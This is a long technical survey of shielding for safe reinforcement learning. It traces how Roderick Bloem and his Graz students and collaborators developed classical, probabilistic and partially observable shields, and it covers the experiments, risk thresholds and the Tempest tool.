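# Roderick Bloem's influence on shielding research: how the method spread through his students and collaborators

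## Where shielding came from and who worked on it with Bloem

Shielding is a method for keeping a learning system safe while it runs. A shield monitors the system's actions and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a breach of a given safety rule. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a formal model of the system's surroundings, which provides a mathematical guarantee of safety as long as the model is right. Roderick Bloem, a professor of computer science at Graz University of Technology in Austria, introduced shields in 2015 with Bettina Könighofer, Robert Könighofer and Chao Wang. They intended them for digital circuits, but within three years a larger group had applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

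Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. At each step, the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward. Over many episodes it learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. At the start it doesn't know what its actions do, so it has to try them.

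A designer who wants to prevent crashes can attach a large negative reward to them, but the agent learns about the penalty by crashing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that even after training, when the agent has stopped exploring and always takes its best-known action, there is no guarantee that the action is safe. A shield keeps the safety rule separate from the reward.

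### Computing a shield

The classical way to build a shield starts from a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. Researchers usually write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing events over time, and a standard translation turns it into an automaton, a state machine that enters an error state when the rule is broken. They also need an abstract model of the environment, which has to include only the features that matter for safety. A model of a delivery drone, for example, can leave out the air temperature and even the drone's destination. Combining the automaton and the model gives a graph in which some states are unsafe.

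The graph replaces each chance event in the MDP with a move by an opponent, the environment, so it contains no probabilities. This makes it a safety game, a two-player game in which the agent tries to stay out of bad states whatever the environment does.

The 2025 overview uses the example of a drone delivering a package among buildings. The map is a grid with numbered columns and lettered rows. A south-west wind can turn any move into a diagonal one towards the north-east. Buildings occupy 5A, directly east of cell 4A, and 5B, to its north-east. The overview considers two moves from 4A. If the drone flies east, it hits one of the buildings. If it flies north, it reaches the free cell 4B in calm air but hits 5B in a gust. The wind can therefore force a crash after either move, so 4A is dangerous even though the cell itself is free.

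An algorithm finds such cells by working backward from the crashes. It starts with the set of unsafe states, and each round adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can reply with a move that leads into the set. Cell 4A enters in the first round. The second round adds the states from which the environment can force a crash in two steps, and the third adds those from which it can do so in three. The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

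The states that remain outside the set form the winning region *W*, from which the agent can maintain the safety property forever. If δ(*s*, *a*, *e*) is the state that follows when the agent plays *a* in state *s* and the environment responds with *e*, the shield allows exactly those actions *a* for which δ(*s*, *a*, *e*) lies in *W* for every *e*. In a safe cell next to 4A, for example, it blocks any move that could end in 4A. Researchers call such a shield maximally permissive because it allows every safe move.

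A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, which suits learning algorithms that accept a mask of forbidden actions, as versions of several popular ones do. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with nearly any algorithm, but it can interfere with learning because the agent may credit the reward to the action it chose instead of the one the shield executed.

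Because the game does not account for how likely a gust is, the guarantee is absolute and the shield can be very cautious. In some environments no safe strategy exists, which is one reason researchers in Graz later built shields that allow a small computed risk.

### From circuits to learning agents

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, addressed a problem in hardware verification. Engineers can try to prove that a circuit meets its specification, or they can generate a correct circuit from the specification automatically, which is called reactive synthesis. Both methods scale badly, and a complete specification can be as hard to write as the circuit itself. Bloem and his co-authors proposed leaving the design unchanged and synthesising a small extra circuit that enforces only a few critical properties. The procedure does not examine the design, so it also works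 for components from other companies whose source code is secret.

Their main example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red before green passes from one road to the other. The tool produced a shield for these rules in a fraction of a second. Deciding what should happen after a correction was harder. If the controller gives green to both roads, several replacements are legal, and the shield cannot determine which one the designers intended or from which state it should go on monitoring. The shield therefore tracks all the states that a legal output could have led to and narrows them down as further outputs arrive. It may deviate from the design for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs within that window, the shield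 still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small.

The journal article *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) extended this work. All four original authors wrote it with Ufuk Topcu and Mohammed Alshiekh of the University of Texas at Austin and Laura Humphrey of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Some specifications allow no fixed bound *k*, including three of the nine sets of rules they tested on a bus arbiter, a circuit that shares a data line among components. For these cases the article uses "admissible" shields, which hand back control as soon as the design's own behaviour permits. These shields come from a 2016 paper by Humphrey, the two Könighofers and Topcu.

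The second half of the article replaces the circuit with a person who plans routes for a drone. The shield lists safe waypoints before the person chooses, which makes it a pre-shield. In one simulated mission, the drone has already spent the maximum of two time steps in a restricted zone. The shield disables the two waypoints inside the zone, leaves the two reachable ones outside it available, and shows the operator why.

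Alshiekh, Bloem, Rüdiger Ehlers, Bettina Könighofer, Scott Niekum and Topcu applied shielding to RL in a separate paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They posted a long version in August 2017, a month before the journal article appeared online, and published a shorter one at AAAI 2018, a major AI conference. Later accounts disagree about which work came first. The 2025 overview credits the journal article with introducing shields for RL in one passage and dates the first such work to 2018 in another. The credit belongs to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which has the definitions, the synthesis algorithm, a convergence argument and experiments. The journal article has no learning agent. Its introduction lists machine learning as one reason why engineers cannot fully model some systems in advance, but it leaves shields for learning systems to future research.

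Bloem presents the two applications as one problem. In his talk abstract *Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, he asks the owner of an RL system, "Sure, it works great, but does it give you any guarantees?" He then promises modules that make a system work correctly even if it has bugs, and that keep its behaviour close to the original if the bugs are few, a description that would also fit a traffic light controller.

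However, the RL shield is constructed differently. It has no recovery phase and no bound *k*, and it follows directly from the winning region. Alshiekh and his co-authors illustrate it with a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, outflow is 0 to 1, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The game combines a six-state automaton for the rules with a 100-state model of the water level, and adds one error state and one state for behaviour that the model excludes, which makes 602 states. Solving it yields a shield with two thresholds that were not written into the specification. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres, and blocks closing it when only about 3 litres are left.

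The paper also proves that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out. The environment and the shield together form another MDP. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore also converges with a shield, provided that the shield's way of replacing actions stays fixed and the agent can observe the shield's state where that matters.

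### The experiments

The long version covers pre-shields and post-shields, but the AAAI version keeps only the post-shield. Its experiments vary whether the agent submits one action or a ranked list of three, from which the shield takes the first safe one. They also vary whether an action that the shield replaces receives a penalty or the reward its replacement earned.

The first test put a robot in a 9×9 grid, where it had to visit coloured regions in order without a collision. Alshiekh and colleagues compared a shielded agent with two unshielded ones, one of which faced a large penalty for unsafe actions. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded agent tended to learn faster. According to the long version of the paper, the agent with the large penalty also did not reach the top score of the other two. This is direct evidence, though from only one small grid,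 that a larger penalty is a poor substitute for a shield.

On a 15×9 grid with a moving obstacle, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action, or were penalized when the shield overruled them, settled on worse paths. The shield kept every variant safe, but how well the agent performed depended on how the designers connected the shield to it.

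The remaining tests were a simulated car, the water tank and a simplified Pacman. The car drove around a block with sensors that detected walls less than 60 pixels away, and a neural network chose its heading. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. All agents in the water tank test found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Pacman cleared an 18×5 maze with one ghost from the first episode onward. Every shield took less than seven seconds to compute.

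The long version replaces Pacman with Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all rule violations and left the score unchanged. The AAAI paper's statement that shielding improved learning in every scenario therefore depends a little on which scenarios it included. The 2025 overview warns that a restrictive shield can also slow learning, since an agent may learn something useful from unsafe states.

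These environments were small, and in the grid tests the shield had an exact model. Könighofer (2019) acknowledges in the lecture slides *Shield Synthesis for AI* that the original Pacman game has a huge state space and that no absolute shield exists for it.

### What Topcu, Ehlers and Jansen brought

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* thanks Wang and Robert Könighofer in its acknowledgements for the inspiration and the initial formulation of shields, Ehlers for "great contributions to shields for reinforcement learning", and Topcu for "many interesting ideas". This division of credit is rough, and the collaborators' earlier publications provide the missing detail.

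Topcu came from control, and in 2012 he had worked with Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn and Richard Murray on planning methods that combine continuous control with guarantees in temporal logic. Ehlers, like Bloem, came from reactive synthesis, and in 2015 he published with Bloem and Robert Könighofer on systems that cooperate with their environment. Topcu and Ehlers also wrote a 2014 paper together on systems that tolerate a limited burst of faults. This work was close enough to the first shields that Bloem and colleagues explained the difference.

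Topcu and Ehlers had already combined synthesis with RL. In 2015, with Min Wen, they computed a strategy that leaves several correct actions open in each state and let a learning algorithm choose the best-performing one. This is close to a pre-shield. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the method was incompatible with function approximation, which uses neural networks or similar devices in place of a table of values, and this ruled out complex tasks. The Graz researchers contributed a component that is separate from the learner and needs only a coarse model of what matters for safety. RL shielding thus seems to have joined two lines of research that were already close to each other.

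Nils Jansen, then at RWTH Aachen University, came from probabilistic model checking, the automatic analysis of systems that behave randomly. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015), Junges, Jansen, Topcu and colleagues studied a robot that has a probabilistic model of its environment but does not know the costs of its actions. Their safety rule allows some risk, but the probability of reaching a bad state must stay below a threshold. Before learning starts, they compute a "permissive scheduler", which gives the allowed actions in each state so that every policy using only those actions obeys the rule.

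When a shield tolerates some risk, two actions can each be safe alone but unsafe together. This can't happen in a safety game, where any mixture of allowed actions stays in the winning region. In one example from Junges and colleagues, the risk threshold is 0.3 and two states offer a choice, *a* or *b* in the first and *c* or *d* in the second. Choosing *a* and then *c* leads to the bad state with probability 0.36. The other three combinations are safe, but a scheduler that allows all four actions also allows the unsafe pair. It has to give up *a* or *c*, and the better choice depends on costs that are not yet known. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states. They therefore compute one safe scheduler, use RL to find the best policy it allows, exclude that policy and repeat until the cost is low enough or provably the lowest possible. Jansen had already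 studied this central problem of risk-tolerant shields before he and Sebastian Junges worked on it with the Graz group.

### Similar ideas from elsewhere

The 2025 overview names two lines of work that developed similar ideas without Bloem. The older is supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham set out in 1987. In this theory, a high-level controller disables certain actions of a lower-level one. The overview acknowledges that a shield fits this description, with the RL agent as the lower-level controller. Bloem's group therefore made a narrower contribution than the general idea of disabling dangerous actions. They added an automatic way to build a shield from a temporal-logic rule and an account of how a learning agent behaves when shielded.

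The other is Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), from the same AAAI conference. They use a theorem prover to verify which control choices are safe in a continuous model, and they let the agent learn within those choices. They tested the approach on adaptive cruise control.

The two papers differ in how they handle a wrong model. Every shield depends on its model. If the model marks a harmful state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it, and no shield can ensure that a camera system has recognised an obstacle correctly. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, any behaviour that the model excludes counts as a win for the agent, because the shield has to work only in environments that match the model. When the real environment departs from the model, the guarantee no longer holds and their method does not specify what to do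 next. Fulton and Platzer monitor for such departures while the agent runs. If the environment departs from the model, their agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model covers.

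## Bloem's students in Graz and shields that allow a small risk

According to university sources, three people who worked on shields in Graz were Bloem's students. Bettina Könighofer, a co-author since the first paper in 2015, completed her doctorate under him in 2020. According to the announcement for her lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (2026), she led the TrustedAI group at Lamarr Security Research before joining the Graz faculty in 2023. She is now an assistant professor, and according to her TU Graz page, her goal is shields that engineers can use to certify systems such as those for urban driving and medical devices.

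TU Graz's *Roderick Bloem* page lists Robert Könighofer, another author of the first paper, as a former student but doesn't give his degree. The list is incomplete, since it omits Bettina Könighofer. The third student is Filip Cano Córdoba, whose doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), lists Bloem as advisor on its title page. In the acknowledgements, Cano Córdoba thanks both Bloem and Bettina Könighofer for their guidance. Besides shields for late observations and for cars, the thesis introduces "fairness shields". These monitor a sequence of decisions about people and change some of the decisions, intervening as little as possible, to keep the difference in treatment between groups within a set bound.

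Stefan Pranger, Benedikt Maderbacher and Martin Tappler worked with Bloem, but their pages and papers do not name him as their supervisor. Pranger joined the institute in 2022 as a doctoral student in the Trusted AI group, and his TU Graz page describes him as the main developer of Tempest, a program that computes shields. Maderbacher is a doctoral candidate in formal methods. With Bloem, Könighofer and others, he studies a design related to shields, which switches between an advanced controller and a simpler base controller. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues generate the switching rule automatically and keep the advanced controller active for as long as possible. Tappler, who held posts at the university and at a laboratory it shares with Silicon Austria Labs, contributed methods for learning a model from data.

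### The risk of an action

Classical shields can be too strict, so Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a computed risk in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). Nils Jansen and Alex Serban worked at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Sebastian Junges in Aachen, and Könighofer and Bloem in Graz. The conference version appeared in 2020 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*.

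Computing a risk requires knowing how likely the other actors are to make each move. The researchers observed each opponent, such as a ghost in Pac-Man, in small mazes. They counted how often it moved in each direction while the agent was in a given zone, for example nearby and to the north, and converted the counts into probabilities. This behaviour model can be used in any maze. The shield's model leaves out the dots that Pac-Man eats because they affect only the score. For one maze, this cuts the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹².

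Let val(*s*, *a*) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. This value assumes that the agent makes the safest possible choices from then on. Let opt(*s*) be the smallest such value among the actions in *s*. The shield allows *a* if

δ · val(*s*, *a*) ≤ opt(*s*),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

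Later work from Graz uses an absolute threshold instead. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines an action as safe if its risk is at most a fixed number ε. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) use the same rule in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* but call the number δ.

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose the safest action carries a risk of 0.02 in one state and 0.4 in another. A relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows risks of up to 0.04 in the first state and 0.8 in the second. An absolute shield with ε = 0.05 allows risks of up to 0.05 in the first state, but no action passes in the second, so the shield must use the least risky one. The relative rule is most lenient where the danger is greatest. It is also as strict as a classical shield wherever a risk-free action exists, because any positive risk is then too large. Its practical advantage is that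 the agent always has an allowed action, since the safest one always passes.

Jansen and his co-authors computed the risk over only the next ten steps, because over an unlimited period the probability of an accident is often 1 and errors in the learned model add up. They also calculated the risk from each opponent separately, combined the results, and ignored opponents too far away to reach the agent in time. The largest maze still took about six hours on a single processor core. If the agent stopped making progress, the shield lowered δ until the agent moved on.

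The experiments used a simple learning agent that relied on three features of the game, such as the distance to the nearest dot. The agent earned 10 points per dot and lost 1 per step. It earned 500 points for clearing the maze and lost 500 for getting caught. The table gives the averages that Jansen and colleagues report for 300 training episodes.

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
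|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but looking ten steps ahead was not enough to prevent three or four ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. In the largest maze, the shielded agent's higher score must have come from eating more dots before a ghost caught it. According to the paper's abstract, shielded learning needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes". The shielded agent took a large early lead in these runs, but they were too short to establish how long the unshielded agent would have needed to catch up.

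The second test put a forklift in a warehouse where other forklifts also had to reach the exit, and varied how many crossings near the exit the shield covered. Without a shield, the forklift succeeded in 16% of episodes. Shielding two crossings raised this to 31%, four to 59% and eight to 71%. Shielding more than eight added little. A shield can therefore achieve most of its effect by covering only a few dangerous places, which saves a lot of computation.

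The drone test in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used absolute thresholds. In a simulated grid, wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%. The shields calculated risk over the next 20 steps, with the threshold ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training, but the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and collected more reward than the unshielded agent or the agent with ε = 0. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest path, through a narrow gap between buildings. The two agents allowed some risk also flew between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls, while the agent with ε = 0 made a long detour around the buildings. The benefit of accepting risk presumably depends on how long the detour is, and the test covered only one map.

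### Shields that change while the agent runs

Computing every risk in advance is wasteful if the agent will never visit most of the states. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* moves the computation to run time. The shield uses the time between two decisions to analyse the actions the agent could take next. An older version of Bettina Könighofer's TU Graz page lists Bloem and Tappler among the paper's authors. The group tested this approach on the computer game Snake.

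Another difficulty is that a good model rarely exists at the start. Pranger, Könighofer, Tappler and others proposed a shield that updates its transition probabilities from observed behaviour and recalculates at regular intervals, but someone still has to supply the model's structure. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) removed this requirement too in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*. Their agent explores for a number of episodes and records its actions and observations. An algorithm arranges the records in a tree, merges branches whose continuations are statistically similar, and converts the frequencies into probabilities. The result is an MDP that contains only what matters for safety. The researchers compute a shield from this MDP, let the shielded agent collect more data, and repeat the process.

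The first model has a single state, so the first shield blocks nothing. The agent has to experience some dangerous situations before a shield can detect them. In grid worlds with slippery floors, the later shields prevented many violations. The method can therefore reduce accidents during training, but it does not guarantee safety from the first step.

Tappler and colleagues also apply their relative threshold to the probability of staying safe. With a threshold of 0.95, their shield allows an action that is safe with probability 0.96 even if another action carries no risk. The 2018 formula would block that action. Tappler and colleagues report that Giacobbe and colleagues, who were not part of the Graz group, used the method of looking a fixed number of steps ahead on 31 Atari games.

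### How small risks add up

All these risk calculations assume that the agent will make the safest choices after the current one, but nothing forces it to. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could still break the safety rule with high probability. They considered assuming the worst later choices instead, but found that such a shield might be too restrictive or leave the agent with no allowed action.

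*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with two actions, A and B, and a limit of 0.1 on the risk of an accident over four steps. Suppose A is harmless and B causes an accident with probability 0.1. At each step, the shield calculates that taking B now and A from then on carries a risk of 0.1, so it allows B. If the agent chooses B all four times, the probability of an accident is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Over 20 steps, it would be about 0.88.

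The authors accepted this drawback knowingly. The alternative is a permissive scheduler, of the kind Junges, Jansen and Topcu studied in 2015, which would allow B only once. In the 2025 article, they object that such schedulers are conservative, hard to compute, and restrict the agent because of earlier risks even when nothing went wrong. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to keep the next few steps safe, but weaker if the aim is to limit the risk of a whole mission, because that limit has to include risks the agent has already taken.

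A relative threshold would block B here, since A has no risk, but it can fail in other cases. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe a model in which even the safest choices lead to a bad state with probability 0.1. In each of two successive states, a riskier action raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.19. Taking both raises it to 0.271. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both, because half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. The total risk can therefore exceed a limit of 0.2, even though either action alone would stay within it.

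A shield that remembers the first choice could block the second. However, Heck, Junges and their co-authors prove that memory is not always enough. In their example, the agent goes down one of two branches with equal probability. On each branch, it can choose a safe action or one that always leads to a bad state, and the limit on the risk of reaching a bad state is 0.5. An agent that chooses the fatal action on only one branch meets the limit, but an agent that chooses it on both is certain to reach a bad state.

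Suppose the agent arrives on the left branch and chooses the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with an agent that would have been careful on the right and was therefore safe overall. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal action on the right branch in other runs, which interferes with an agent that is careful only on the left. A single run never visits both branches, so the shield cannot tell from the run's history which kind of agent it is monitoring. Similar examples exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, so no general method can produce shields that are always both safe and maximally permissive. A classical shield, whose limit is 0, does have both properties.

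Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent makes the safest choices on every branch it has not visited, and a pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous ones. In the model where the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, the highest is 0.271 and the limit is 0.2, only the optimistic shield lets the agent toss a coin between the safe and the risky action in the first state. This shield starts with a budget of 0.1, the gap between the limit and the lowest risk, and the coin toss uses 0.045 of it. The pessimistic shield first requires the agent to lower the worst-case risk by 0.071, to the limit, and the coin toss lowers it by only 0.0405.

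The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent but can let an unsafe one through. The pessimistic shield guarantees safety, but in the experiments it allowed the same actions as a classical shield. A "saturated" shield is between the two. It is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the two-branch example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action on the left and another allows it on the right. The researchers build towards such shields from a log of the agent's choices, adding a choice only if the most dangerous policy that the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order of the log matters because an early choice can use up risk that a more valuable later choice would have needed. The log may also have to be very large.

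### Letting the agent divide its risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the impossibility proof. It proves that, under mild assumptions, its shield is sound (every policy it admits is safe) and optimal (it admits every safe policy).

Their shield starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted risk. Whenever the agent acts, it must assign a budget to each state that could come next. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget. In the two-branch example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The shield then allows the fatal action on the left and blocks it on the right. The agent can also do the reverse, but it cannot assign 1 to both branches, because the average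 would be 1.

The two results are compatible because the shields receive different information. In the framework of Heck and colleagues, the shield receives the run so far and the agent's current choice of action, neither of which shows what the agent would do on the other branch. The budgets supply this information before chance selects a branch, but the agent must then plan how to divide its risk, even for states it may never reach. Engineers therefore cannot simply attach this shield to a finished agent that outputs only actions.

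Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also address wrong models. They use sampled data to estimate a range for each transition probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence. The shield must meet the limit even for the worst probabilities in those ranges. More data narrows the ranges, so the shield becomes less restrictive. In their experiments, it kept the agent safe in environments whose probabilities were initially unknown, while shields that relied on single best estimates could violate the limit.

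### Tempest and the limited use of shields

Researchers in Graz compute their probabilistic shields with Tempest, which extends the model checker Storm. Pranger and Könighofer write that, to their knowledge, Tempest is the only available tool that generates shields for probabilistic environments. They also write that shielding "has seen limited application in RL".

Most RL researchers write in Python, but Tempest ran from the command line and produced a table of actions that users had to read into their own programs. The new Python library, TempestPy, connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning agents and simulated environments. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold, and must write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. TempestPy computes the risk of every action once, before training, and then works as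 a pre-shield or a post-shield.

The other reason is that someone has to model the environment in a specialist language called PRISM and decide which details affect safety, and many RL researchers lack the skills to do this. Pranger and Könighofer automate this step for MiniGridSafe, their collection of small grid worlds with random events and additional agents, but users still have to build the model for any other environment.

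Their account of the obstacles is plausible, but it comes from the tool's developers and is not based on a survey of RL researchers. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar pattern of adoption, with early applications in computer games and only recent ones in robotics and autonomous driving.

TempestPy also does not solve the problem of accumulating risk. Pranger and Könighofer describe its calculations as sound, but this refers to the accuracy of the computed probabilities. The shield still checks each action against a fixed threshold, assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. With a threshold of 0.1, it would allow action B every time in the four-step example.

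## Shields for agents with incomplete or late information, including cars

A shield needs the agent's current state to look up which actions are allowed. A robot with a limited field of view often cannot determine its state, because several states produce the same sensor readings. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself.

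*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022; published at AAAI in 2023) combined shields for POMDPs with modern learning algorithms. Steven Carr, who worked with Ufuk Topcu in Austin, wrote it with Topcu, Sebastian Junges and Nils Jansen. Bloem took no part in the paper, but he had already written about shields with all three of Carr's co-authors.

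### Tracking where the agent could be

If an agent knows every probability in a POMDP, it can calculate a belief, which gives the probability of being in each state. Carr and colleagues use only the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in, given what it has done and observed. If this set is *B*, and the agent takes action *a* and then observes *z*, the new set is

*B′* = { *s′* : *a* can lead from some *s* in *B* to *s′*, and the agent can observe *z* in *s′* }.

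*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses a small maze as an example. Three short passages lead south from a corridor. The middle one ends at the goal and the outer two end in traps. The agent senses only which neighbouring cells are open, so once it is inside a passage, it cannot tell which one it is in.

Suppose the agent could be in the left or the middle passage. Moving south might end in a trap, so the shield blocks it. Moving north is safe and takes the agent to the corridor. If it then observes openings only to the east and south, it must be in the left corner, so the belief support shrinks to one cell. The agent can now walk to the middle passage, where the shield lets it go south.

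The safety rule requires a zero probability of entering a trap, so moving south breaks it whether the agent was in the left passage with a probability of 1% or 99%. Junges and colleagues use the general result that two beliefs with the same support are either both safe or both unsafe. A designer therefore has to know that a wheel can slip, but not how often it does, which the probabilistic shields from Graz do require.

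The model may also include transitions that never happen in reality, as long as it leaves out none that do. Extra transitions only make the shield stricter. (One sentence in the paper by Carr and colleagues states this condition the wrong way round, but their formal definition is correct.)

However, their experiments use a stronger rule, which also requires that the agent can still reach a goal. For this rule, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, since the agent's only route to the goal could otherwise depend on a transition that doesn't exist. The stronger rule keeps the agent out of dead ends, but it doesn't force the agent to move toward the goal. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will reach the goal with probability 1, but this can take arbitrarily long.

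### Finding the winning region with a logic solver

The winning region now consists of belief supports, and there can be too many to check one by one. One of the test problems has only 37 states but about 1.1 billion belief supports.

Junges and colleagues instead use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that meet a list of constraints. Some variables record which actions a policy takes after each observation, and others record which states the policy can reach. The constraints require at least one action for every observation. If a state is marked reachable, every state that the policy's actions could lead to from there must also be marked reachable. No reachable state may be bad. To ensure progress, each reachable state gets a rank, and at least one of its possible next states must have a lower rank, down to the goal. Any solution describes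 a safe policy and a part of the winning region.

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Martin Chmelík and Jessica Davies had developed an encoding of this kind in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015). Their method looks for one policy from one starting point, and the user has to choose in advance how much memory the policy has and the maximum path length. Memory matters in the maze because an agent has to go north in an outer passage and south in the middle one, but receives the same observation in both.

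Junges and colleagues avoid this choice by reusing earlier solutions. Once the solver finds a policy that wins from the two corners of the corridor, they add the whole policy as a single action, which they call a shortcut. An agent in an outer passage can then go north and take the shortcut. The solver continues until it can find no policy that wins from a new belief support.

Every belief support found this way is safe, but the method may miss some safe ones, and the shield would then block more than necessary. Junges and colleagues report that their results matched the largest possible winning regions on their test problems. But the exact method they used for comparison finished on only three of the twelve problems, so the evidence for the other nine is weak.

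### Learning with and without the shield

Carr and colleagues tested the shields in six grid worlds. In one, *Refuel*, a rover has to cross the grid without running out of energy. In another, *Evade*, a robot with limited vision has to escape from a faster one. The largest world had 5,976 states, and each shield took less than three minutes to compute. They trained agents with five algorithms: DQN, double DQN, PPO, a version of soft actor-critic, and REINFORCE. The new element in their work was partial observability. They write that they knew of no earlier work that combined shields with deep RL, but the simulated car in the 2017 paper by Alshiekh, Bloem and others already used a neural network.

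The following table shows the number of safety violations by the REINFORCE agent over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six worlds. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the safety rule in about 63% of its training episodes. The zeros were expected because the shield's model matched the simulated world exactly. The last two rows are more informative. Carr and colleagues trained the agent with the shield for 1,000 episodes, then either removed it at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. An agent that loses its shield all at once has little experience of what happens after an unsafe action. If the shield fades, the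 agent makes a few mistakes and learns from them while the shield still prevents most others.

The shield was still partly active during some of the episodes in which the fading agent made its 27 mistakes, so the low count of 5 violations after learning is better evidence that the agent had learned to act safely. Because there were still some violations, the abstract's claim that such agents "remain safe" is slightly too strong.

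Carr and colleagues tested whether an agent could do as well with the shield's information but without the shield itself. In *Obstacle*, a grid with hidden traps, they gave an unshielded agent the observation, the belief support and the list of actions that the shield would allow. It still performed far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. In the same grid, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. The shield helps learning partly because the agent avoids crashing for long enough to find the reward.

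This advantage almost disappeared in *Evade*. A random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, so even the shielded learner rarely saw a reward. The shield also had little to block. When it ruled out a move, the agent could usually make another that was just as good, or scan the grid to find its pursuer. The collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway, so the unshielded agent earned almost as much reward as the shielded one.

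In *Refuel*, a shield could even reduce the reward. An unshielded rover often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. A shielded rover had to go back to recharge, so it ran out of time in short episodes. This disadvantage faded in longer episodes.

### Dividing one shield into several

The number of belief supports can grow exponentially with the number of states, so even a modest grid can be too large. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and use the method of Junges and colleagues to compute a shield for each. Each local model covers one part and the cells just across its border. If the goal is in another part, the border cells on the way to it serve as a local goal.

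While the agent runs, each local shield tracks the possible states in its own part and lists the allowed actions. The agent may take only actions that appear on every list. This table shows some of the computation times. The first number after each name is the width of the grid.

| Problem | States in the whole model | One shield (seconds) | Local shields (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 | 2 |
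| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | timed out | 1,605 |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | timed out | 860 |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 |

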